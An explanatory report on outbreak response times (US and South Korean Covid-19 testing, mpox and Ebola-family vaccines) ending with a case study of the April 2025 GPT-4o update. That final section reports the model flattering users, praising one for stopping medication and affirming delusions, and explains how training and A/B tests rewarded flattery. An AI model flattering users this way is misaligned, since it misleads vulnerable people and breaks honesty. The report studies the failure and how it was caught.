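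The FDA was also slow to realise how little testing was happening. It dealt with test developers and had no regular contact with the laboratories that ran the tests, so it assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC's kit. It learned otherwise from the press. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC replied that seven were using the kit, and that these seven and its own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

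On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, replied two days later that the agency would approve outside tests quickly if they were accurate enough. On 29 February the FDA began allowing qualified laboratories to start testing as soon as they had validated their own tests and notified the agency, as long as they sent in a full application within 15 business days. The FDA also asked for fewer patient samples and accepted more artificial ones, which developers make by adding viral material to human specimens.

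Seven laboratories used the new policy in the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. Supply of CDC's own test also grew quickly once outside manufacturers were making it, from over a million tests released in the first week of March to over ten million in the third week. Many hospitals still couldn't test everyone they wanted to in mid-March, partly because swabs, reagents and other supplies had run short.

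### South Korea's emergency route

South Korea had made a similar mistake in 2015, during an outbreak of MERS that infected 186 people and killed 38. The national disease control agency, KCDC, did all the testing itself until 30 May. It then brought in 17 regional public laboratories and, in early June, commercial laboratories and 40 hospitals. No test had regulatory approval, so the hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which were reliable (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025, *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*).

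The government then created an emergency authorisation for tests and set up a standing group of officials and private experts. It also raised its budget for infectious diseases from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020). Part of the money went to companies developing tests.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, officials called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They said they needed a test immediately and promised quick approval. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) invited applications the next day, and on 29 January it published its own test method for companies to copy. On 31 January it gave regional laboratories a test that took 6 hours instead of 24 (KCDC, 2020). Together, these laboratories could test up to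 2,000 people a day.

The regulator authorised the first commercial kit, from Kogene Biotech, on 4 February. According to The Japan Times, Kogene's was the only kit that worked at first. The regulator authorised a second kit, from Seegene, on 12 February. If KCDC had picked one company at the January meeting, it would probably have picked one that wasn't ready.

Forty-seven hospitals and other medical institutions began using authorised kits on 7 February, and national capacity rose to about 20,000 tests a day. On 18 February officials found a case linked to a church in Daegu, a large city in the south-east. By 10 March the city had tested almost all of the church's roughly 10,000 local members, and about 40% had the virus. Daily new cases nationwide fell from a peak of 909 to 87 on 18 March. Contact tracing and isolation also contributed to the fall, but officials could hardly have traced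 an outbreak of this size with 2,000 tests a day.

South Korea tested the quality of Covid-19 kits before authorising them, so the many accounts that say it took a risk on quality while the United States was careful are only partly right. KCDC and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine ran each kit themselves, and recommended it for authorisation only if it performed at least as well as KCDC's own test. Laboratories had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could start, and the government then checked their early results against its own. Because the government ran the kit evaluation itself, companies depended less on finding their own patient samples.

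Practice also helped. South Korea first used the emergency route for Zika in 2016, when private laboratories began testing about 60 days after the decision to involve them. For Covid-19 this took 10 days. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the experience with Zika, since both tests used PCR and officials could reuse the procedures. They work for the Korean agency and have reason to present its record well, but they also warn that the process would take much longer for a wholly unfamiliar pathogen or in a country without its own test makers. Some Korean doctors were less satisfied with the preparations. *COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the government had not built the specialised infectious disease hospitals that experts wanted after MERS.

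### The spread that scarce tests hid

Because tests were scarce, CDC generally limited them until 27 February to close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently travelled to China. If a traveller brought the virus in unnoticed, the people that traveller infected did not qualify for a test, and neither did anyone they went on to infect.

These criteria also made the shortage harder to see. CDC said on 21 February that testing met the country's needs, which may well have been true for the people who qualified. Officials found few cases because they tested few people, and the low count gave them little reason to test more.

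Other forms of surveillance didn't make up for the lack of testing. Health departments track how many patients come in with coughs and fevers, but the numbers looked normal for flu season, as CDC staff explain in *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*. In Santa Clara County, California, doctors confirmed a case with no known source on 27 February. The county then tested patients at four urgent care centres between 5 and 14 March. About 8% of those with respiratory symptoms had Covid-19.

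In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) estimated how many infections had gone undetected. They started from the known cases among travellers and simulated the chains of infection that could have followed, with each infected person passing the virus to 2.7 others on average. They fitted the model to the 39 deaths from local transmission that the United States had reported by 12 March, since severe cases are harder to miss than mild ones.

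The central estimate was 108,689 local infections by that date, against 1,514 reported cases. The 95% interval runs from about 1,000 infections to 14 million, because small differences in how fast the virus spreads compound over ten weeks. Still, more than four-fifths of the simulations had over 10,000 infections, so the conclusion that officials missed most infections is much more certain than the estimate of how many there were. The model also suggests that for about a month the country detected fewer than 10% of local infections with symptoms, with a low of 1.5% around 24 February.

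The faulty kit was only partly to blame. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021), which used a different model, estimated that by 8 March the United States had detected about 9 in every 1,000 infections and Europe 35. Europe did not use CDC's kit but still missed more than 95% of infections, and most European countries had also tied testing to travel from China. Working kits in early February would have helped Americans much more if CDC had widened its testing criteria at the same time.

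### Inaccurate tests after the rules were loosened

Hahn defended the FDA's caution by arguing that wildly inaccurate tests would be worse than none. Events after 29 February give his argument some support. Of the first seven laboratories to start testing under the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 applications from laboratories that had developed their own tests and found such problems in 82. Some patients may have received wrong results in the weeks before the FDA reviewed a laboratory's application, although the inspector general's reviewers could not establish how much harm those results did.

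The rollout of antibody tests went much worse. These tests detect signs of a past infection in the blood and can't reliably diagnose a current one. The FDA saw them mainly as a research tool and wanted to save its reviewers' time for diagnostic tests. On 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation, provided they validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and included suitable information with the tests. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose Covid-19 or had FDA approval. When the FDA tightened its policy on 4 May, only 12 had been through its review.

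Under the new policy, manufacturers had to apply for authorisation within ten business days or stop distributing their tests. The FDA also had the National Cancer Institute, a government research centre, test the products, and published the results. About two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. By November the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests and had customs officers stop nearly 80 foreign ones at the border. CNN (2021) reported that two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later conceded that the agency had let antibody tests onto the market too quickly.

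### One supplier and one gate

In February 2020 the United States relied on the CDC as its only supplier of tests, and in practice only the CDC could get the FDA's authorisation. A faulty batch of CDC kits stopped most public health laboratories from testing, and the authorisation rule kept hospitals and universities from filling in. Each problem would have done less damage alone. With a working CDC kit, public laboratories could at least have started testing in early February. If other laboratories had been free to use their own tests, some could have carried on testing when the kit failed.

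South Korea also had a single point of approval, since private laboratories could use only authorised kits. But it invited many companies to apply, told them how the government's own test worked and did the comparison for them. The antibody tests show why simply removing the approval requirement was a poor alternative. Shuren and Stenzel drew a similar conclusion and proposed that the federal government, or a body it appoints, should prepare before an outbreak to evaluate test accuracy, RAPS reported. This would spare each developer the search for patient samples. They also wanted governments to agree in advance to share such samples as soon as a new threat appears, according to CLP.

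## Mpox and Sudan virus vaccines: doses that existed before the outbreak

When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022, a vaccine already existed. The FDA had approved MVA-BN, made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, against both diseases in 2019, so nobody had to design a vaccine or wait for a large trial. Even so, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), the country with the heaviest toll, did not begin vaccinating until 5 October 2024, which was 805 days after WHO first declared mpox an international emergency.

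| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2022 | WHO declares an international emergency, which it ends in May 2023 |
| June 2024 | The DRC's regulator approves MVA-BN |
| 13 and 14 August 2024 | Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declares a continental emergency, and WHO declares a second international one |
| 5 September 2024 | The first 99,100 doses reach Kinshasa, a gift from the European Union |
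| 13 September 2024 | WHO prequalifies MVA-BN |
| 5 October 2024 | The DRC starts vaccinating in the eastern city of Goma |
| 5 September 2025 | WHO ends the second emergency |

About 700 of the 805 days passed before the Congolese regulator approved the vaccine. Richer countries had bought most of the doses available in 2022 for their own outbreaks, and donors with spare doses could hardly send them for general use in a country that had not approved the vaccine. No African country received doses outside research studies until 27 August 2024, when the United States gave 10,000 to Nigeria.

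The next obstacle was prequalification, WHO's check that a product meets international standards of quality, safety and efficacy. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buy vaccines for poorer countries, and both normally wait for prequalification or WHO's quicker emergency listing. They have good reason to wait, since many of the countries they supply can't assess a new vaccine themselves. But WHO didn't invite makers of mpox vaccines to apply for an emergency listing until 9 August 2024. It then took 35 days to prequalify MVA-BN, relying largely on the review by the European regulator, which had approved the vaccine for mpox in July 2022. WHO could probably have finished much sooner.

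Gavi agreed to buy 500,000 doses five days after WHO prequalified the vaccine, and UNICEF signed a contract later in September at up to $65 a dose. Donors did not have to wait for prequalification, and the European Union's first shipment arrived eight days before it. WHO's timing therefore delayed the large purchases but not the first doses.

Those purchases mattered because donations covered little of the need. Africa CDC estimated that the continent needed 10 million doses, which would cost up to $650 million at UNICEF's price. By mid-September 2024 the DRC had about 265,000 doses, enough for some 130,000 people at two doses each. Deliveries to all of Africa did not pass three million doses until 2025.

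Even after doses arrived in Kinshasa, 30 days passed before anyone was vaccinated. The vaccine has to stay frozen until a few weeks before use, Goma is about 1,500 kilometres from the capital, and health workers needed training. WHO's first decision covered only adults, although children made up more than half of the Congolese cases. In January 2026 mpox was still affecting 20 African countries, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS).

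### Uganda in 2022: vaccine without vials

Sudan virus is a close relative of the Ebola virus that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016. Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against that virus (known as Zaire), isn't expected to work against Sudan virus. When Uganda declared a Sudan virus outbreak on 20 September 2022, three experimental vaccines existed, but almost none of the material was in injectable form.

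Parish, Stavale and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Vaccines to Improve Preparedness for Filovirus Outbreaks*, describe the scramble for Sudan virus vaccine doses. They work for BARDA, the American agency that paid for two of the three candidates. WHO's advisers preferred a vaccine from IAVI, a non-profit developer, because it differed from Ervebo only in its surface protein. IAVI had no finished doses, but Merck, which makes Ervebo, happened to have some of the new vaccine in bulk from an earlier programme and could fill vials from it. The Sabin Vaccine Institute's candidate came second, with about 100 doses. Oxford University's candidate came third. Researchers had tested it only in mice and guinea pigs, not yet in monkeys.

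Doses of all three vaccines reached Uganda in early December, 79 or 80 days after the declaration. By then the last patient had left hospital, and officials were waiting for the required 42 days without a new case to pass before declaring the outbreak over. They declared it over on 11 January 2023, after 164 confirmed and probable cases. Isolation, contact tracing and safe burials had ended the outbreak without anyone being vaccinated.

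Parish and colleagues call the lack of finished doses a key bottleneck. Filling vials is an ordinary industrial job that a company can do years in advance. Uganda kept the 2,160 doses of IAVI's vaccine that arrived too late for the 2022 outbreak.

### Uganda in 2025: a trial in four days

The next Sudan virus outbreak began in Kampala. The government declared it on 30 January 2025, and researchers vaccinated the first trial participant on 3 February. *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial* (Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues, 2026) describes what they did each day. On the day of the declaration, they called up staff who had trained for the 2022 trial that never started. Ethics and regulatory clearance came the next day, while the staff took a refresher course. The teams set up refrigeration and rehearsed on 1 February, then collected the vaccine from the national medical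 store on 2 February.

They could move at this pace because of work done over the previous two and a half years:

- The vaccine was already in the country. The manufacturer only had to go through the temperature records to confirm that it had stayed cold enough.
- Ethics boards and the regulator had approved the trial protocol in 2022. The investigators had kept it up to date since then, so reviewers were looking at a document they knew.
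- Up to 100 trained people were available, and the investigators divided them into six field teams.
- Makerere University's Lung Institute, which ran the trial, had permission from WHO and the health ministry to spend its own money until theirs arrived.
- The ministry let the researchers into the isolation centres where potential participants were in quarantine.

The last two are easy to overlook, but a team that had vaccine but no money for fuel, or no access to patients' contacts, would still have lost days. With so much in place, detection became the longer delay. The first patient doctors identified had fallen ill on 20 or 21 January, according to the journal column *Public health round-up*, nine or ten days before the declaration.

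Rwanda's response to Marburg virus, which belongs to the same family as Sudan virus, suggests that Uganda's speed was not just luck. *Ethical approval processes for research during public health emergencies in Africa* reports that Rwanda began a vaccine trial 10 days into its 2024 outbreak, helped by investigational doses and recent simulation exercises. More than 1,700 people took part, according to the Sabin Vaccine Institute.

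### What 14 cases can show

Uganda used ring vaccination. When a patient tests positive, health workers list the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. This group is called a ring, and vaccinating it is meant to surround the virus with people who can't pass it on. This takes far fewer doses than vaccinating a city. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the researchers defined three rings on the first day, the first with about 40 contacts.

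Researchers can turn ring vaccination into an experiment by randomly assigning some rings to immediate vaccination and others to vaccination 21 days later. Everyone eventually gets the vaccine, which makes the trial easier to defend to frightened families. If the vaccine works, fewer people should fall ill in the immediate rings than in the delayed ones during those three weeks. Such a trial in Guinea, during the West African epidemic, provided the evidence that Ervebo works. There were no cases among vaccinated people from ten days after the injection.

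But, as in the Covid-19 vaccine trials, the comparison depends on people falling ill. Suppose the vaccine does nothing and the two groups of rings are the same size. Each case is then equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that all of them fall in the delayed group is

P = (1/2)^k

where k is the number of cases. With two cases the chance is 25%, so such a result would mean very little. With five it is about 3%, and even that overstates the evidence because people in one ring often catch the virus from the same source.

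Uganda's outbreak had 14 cases and four deaths and officially ended on 26 April (IAVI, 2025). The researchers randomised 17 rings. Some of the 14 cases were the patients around whom they drew the rings, so those cases can't count as evidence for or against the vaccine. The trial almost certainly can't establish how well the vaccine protects people, and its results were still unpublished in June 2026 (Hempel, Hawley and colleagues, *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine*, 2026). It did show that a team can start a randomised study within four days of a declaration, and it exposed practical problems, such as the long journey of blood samples to a single laboratory in Entebbe.

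Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty* that rapid mobilisation doesn't guarantee durable evidence. They are right, though the alternative to a small trial in 2025 was no trial. Researchers may also find it easier to combine data from several small outbreaks if they keep the same protocol.

### The DRC in 2026: a virus nobody had prepared for

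On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus. It has become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, with 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

Detection failed first. The laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, got negative results because it used the standard Ebola test, which was optimised for the Zaire virus (IPPS's *Day Zero*). Only PCR and genetic sequencing revealed the real cause. Estimates of the time lost differ widely. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), by CEPI, the international coalition that funds much epidemic vaccine research, puts the gap between the first case and the report to WHO at under two weeks. BBC News' *We are chasing Ebola virus* (2026) says the outbreak began at least three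 months before it was declared. The longer estimate fits better with the 676 cases the DRC had confirmed by 11 June, less than four weeks after declaring the outbreak.

No vaccine against Bundibugyo virus had entered human trials. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that the virus had caused only two earlier outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012, and that developers had concentrated on Zaire. Ugwu and colleagues describe a cycle in which low demand slows development, so each outbreak begins before a candidate vaccine is ready to test.

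Vaccine platforms shortened the first steps. Once it had the essential materials, the Serum Institute of India took two weeks to make trial doses of Oxford's new vaccine, which uses the same carrier virus as the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. The first volunteer received one in Britain on 24 July, 70 days after the declaration. Moderna's mRNA candidate followed on 4 August. But Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) records that the DRC's efficacy trial, Tumaini, gave its first injection only on 26 October. That was two months after the 100-day mark. Oxford's vaccine joined Tumaini on 30 November.

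That first injection was Ervebo, which had been in an international stockpile all along. Whether it works against Bundibugyo virus is uncertain, because the surface proteins of the two viruses share only about 65% of their building blocks. WHO's advisers gave it no priority in May. According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026), they changed their minds on 31 July, when new data pointed to possible cross-protection. The stockpile's managers released 70,000 doses, 20,000 of them for a trial. The trial vaccinated its first participant 87 days after the advisers' decision. CEPI described the protocol as still in development on 25 August, and on 13 October the trial was awaiting ethical and regulatory approval (CEPI, *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial*, 2026).

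| Outbreak | Ready beforehand | Days from declaration to first injection in an outbreak trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | Bulk vaccine, very few filled vials | None given; doses arrived after 79 or 80 days |
| Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | Investigational doses, rehearsed staff | About 10 |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Filled doses in the country, approved protocol, trained staff | 4 |
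| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026: Ervebo | Licensed doses for a related virus | 164 |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026: Oxford vaccine | Platform and factory, no tested vaccine | 199 |

The 2026 trial was harder to run than Uganda's because armed conflict affects the region, and WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. But trials of treatments started much sooner in the same place. One, PARTNERS, enrolled its first patient on 2 July, 48 days after the declaration. Researchers had agreed its core protocol in February 2024 for this whole family of viruses, so they only had to add an annex for Bundibugyo (IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026)). Its drugs had also been tested before, which explains part of its lead over the new vaccines but not its lead over Ervebo. The protocol was still usable against a different virus because it covered the whole family, unlike Uganda's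 stored doses. Anyone pre-approving AI patches will also have to decide how broad a category each approval should cover.

General preparations had gaps too. CEPI activated six networks of laboratories and other partners within three days of WHO's emergency declaration. The networks had survivors' blood samples and the reagents to study them, but lost time negotiating agreements to move the samples across borders. A shortage of samples had also delayed American test developers in 2020.

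Ring vaccination also needs a list of contacts, which is hard to draw up when patients die without being seen by health workers. *100 days of Ebola and the race to stop the spread* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that officials were tracing 84% of contacts by 18 August, up from 9% in the first week. Such figures usually count only people already on a list. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026), and many of those patients' contacts were probably never listed. Unlike Uganda's epidemic, this one is now large enough to show whether a vaccine works, but a successful vaccine will still have to reach people the health services are missing.

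### The price of standing ready

The United States let about 20 million doses of mpox vaccine expire in the years before 2022, and had roughly 2,400 usable doses in its national stockpile when that year's outbreak began. Replacing the expired doses on schedule would have meant repeatedly buying a vaccine that nobody was using. Uganda's small stock lasted long enough to be useful, but only because the university kept a 2,434-litre cold store running and someone recorded the temperature for more than two years.

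Trained staff are harder to keep ready than vaccine doses. The Ugandan field workers still needed a refresher course in 2025, and their employers had to keep them within reach between outbreaks. A trained team also loses its value if its members take other jobs, so the cost of maintaining one recurs even when no virus appears.

Some of the money goes to candidates that fail. In 2022 Oxford and the Serum Institute rushed to make 40,000 doses of their Sudan virus vaccine. *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases* reports that the vaccine later failed to protect monkeys and its development stopped. The work may not have been entirely wasted, since the same partners used the same platform to make a Bundibugyo vaccine four years later. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that they have now made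 about 620,000 doses of it, though no one yet knows whether it protects people.

Approval doesn't guarantee that a product will stay available either. Janssen's two-dose Ebola vaccine won European approval in 2020 based on antibody and animal data. The doses are given about eight weeks apart, which makes the vaccine awkward to use in an outbreak. The European Commission withdrew its authorisation in May 2026 (IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*). That left Ervebo as the only licensed Ebola vaccine in the same month that the new epidemic was declared.

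Being unprepared costs more than preparing, but the costs come all at once. Africa CDC and WHO asked for $518 million for the first six months of the Bundibugyo response, and agencies had disbursed $333.2 million by late August. CEPI wrote in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that it needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. A few thousand filled vials and an approved protocol would have cost a small fraction of that, but nobody could have known in 2025 that Bundibugyo was the virus to prepare for.

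Ugwu and colleagues doubt that a factory for a single rare virus could stay open, because it would stand idle between outbreaks. They would rather pay African plants that already make or bottle other vaccines to switch over in an emergency, with the contracts and the transfer of know-how settled beforehand.

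## The GPT-4o update that flattered users, and its withdrawal in April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, turned out to flatter users. OpenAI needed no equivalent of a standby vaccine factory to respond, because it could restore the version it had been running a week earlier. It did so within five days of starting to release the update. Nearly every circumstance favoured a quick response, yet much of the fault stayed in service until August.

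### Five days from release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Days since release began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | 0 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | 1 | The update reaches all users, and complaints begin |
| Sunday 27 April | 3 | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | 4 | The rollback begins |
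| Tuesday 29 April | 5 | Free users, then paying users, are back on the earlier version |

Most of these dates come from the detailed account OpenAI published on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, dates the decision to withdraw the update to Sunday. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that paying users had the earlier version by late that day.

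Detection took about three of the five days. OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage data and feedback while users posted screenshots of the model's absurd praise. The remaining steps were quick because OpenAI ran every copy of the model and could replace them all without asking anyone. The earlier version was intact and had been in public use for about a month, so it hardly needed a release test. Anyone could also recognise the symptom from a screenshot. OpenAI didn't have to know the cause before acting, and its teams met to look for one on Monday, the day the rollback began.

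### How training came to favour flattery

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It also added a new signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, to the weighted reward signals that score answers during training. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably increased the flattery further.

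A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. The total reward for an answer is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × F

where P is the score from the primary signal, F is the score from user feedback, and w is the weight on feedback. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.4 on F, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With no weight on feedback, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.5. It keeps winning until w reaches 0.375. A change that raises w to 0.2 therefore leaves the honest answer ahead, and so does a second change of the same size if engineers test it alone. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

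These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits OpenAI's description. Its engineers often test adjustments separately before combining them, and each part of this update had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It called the whole explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

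### Praise for stopping medication

Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. When another user described stopping their medication and going through a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, according to CNN (2025), "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey."

The exchange is known only from the user's post, and OpenAI declined to comment on it to the BBC, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. But OpenAI acknowledged that the update could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Stopping some medicines suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and a person who has just done so may badly need someone to object.

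About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare kinds of conversation mattered. If one in 100,000 users mentioned a decision like this in a given week, 5,000 people would have received a reply from a model that tended to approve. Few would have complained, because the reply was what they wanted to hear. Most of the public outcry came from people who found the praise ridiculous, and they were probably in the least danger from it.

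### Release tests that rewarded the same fault

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of questions, known as offline evaluations, that covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users seeking help to do harm. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but no test in the release process measured flattery.

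The company then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. This was weak evidence that the update was sound, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would therefore do well on the test.

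Kelsey Piper, a journalist whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but tire of flattery when every answer contains it. If so, a longer trial might have revealed the irritation, but it would have been less likely to reveal harm to people who kept enjoying the praise.

OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good quantitative results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

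The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update was too eager to validate users and had set up a channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees' version is right, OpenAI needed more than better measurement, because people had seen the problem and had no power to stop the release.

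Flattery was already a known risk in AI safety. A researcher had described it in 2021, Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against it. OpenAI had failed to foresee that this update would cause it. Testing might not have shown clearly whether the model flattered users, either. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what such tests would have found if the company had run them. As Fortune (2025) noted, flattering models can give different answers to slightly different wordings of a question, so a short list of test questions could easily miss the fault. Mandatory tests before release have the same limitation, because someone still has to choose the questions.

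### OpenAI's changes to its release process

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It was also adding flattery tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had done neither in April because it expected users to notice little difference.

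Willison (2025) found the company's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. In the second account, OpenAI is unusually frank about its decision to overrule the testers. However, it attached no deadlines or outside checks to its promises, most of which concern preventing a bad release rather than noticing one sooner.

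OpenAI detected the problem faster in a second case five weeks later. On 6 June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute the decision to automated monitoring, which had picked up a rise in content flags. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of discussions among ChatGPT users, describes this as the first known rollback for this reason. OpenAI didn't have to wait for public complaints this time, but content flags presumably mark material that breaks a known rule. Praise for a bad decision would often break none, so the same monitor might well have missed the April fault.

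### Vulnerable users and the slower repair

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also prone to flattery. One user had complained on 18 April, a week before the update, that ChatGPT was suddenly "the biggest suckup I've ever met" (Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*). Altman also blamed the flattery on "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI could have gone back further but did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

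OpenAI also had warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of psychological distress, so OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were.

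OpenAI had only recently begun to study how ChatGPT affects its users' wellbeing. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may do harm, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more.

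In August, OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, and an update on 3 October trained it to recognise distress better. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Measured from the March version to GPT-5, the response took more than four months instead of five days. Much of the delay came from characterising the problem. OpenAI identified the flattery over a weekend but needed months to learn who was at risk from it.

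After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, since any group that large includes many people who are ill. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't establish cause either, and reporters find only the cases they are told about. They are still hard to dismiss because in some of them the chatbot had affirmed the delusion. For instance, it told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality.

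Outside researchers have trouble investigating further. As of August 2026, OpenAI offered no unchanging copy of the later GPT-4o for them to test, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

The courts are now considering these harms. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and cite flattery as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs have also sued, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. The suits cover far more than this update. OpenAI's legal responsibility was still unsettled at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their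 Fight*.

### When rollback is not enough

This was arguably an easy case for rollback, which requires an earlier version without the fault and users who will accept the change.

The first condition was only partly met even in this case. The March version still flattered users, but less, and that was enough to end the outcry. Returning to an even earlier version to remove more of the fault would have meant giving up other improvements. These losses grow the further back a developer goes, so a fault that has been present for several versions may need new training even if a version without it still exists.

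OpenAI ran into the second difficulty in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Many users had become attached to the older model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes users complaining that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying users and did not retire it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

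Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The April update had been out for only a few days, too briefly for many people to come to rely on it. Quick detection therefore limits the harm from a bad version and lets the developer withdraw it while few people will fight to keep it.

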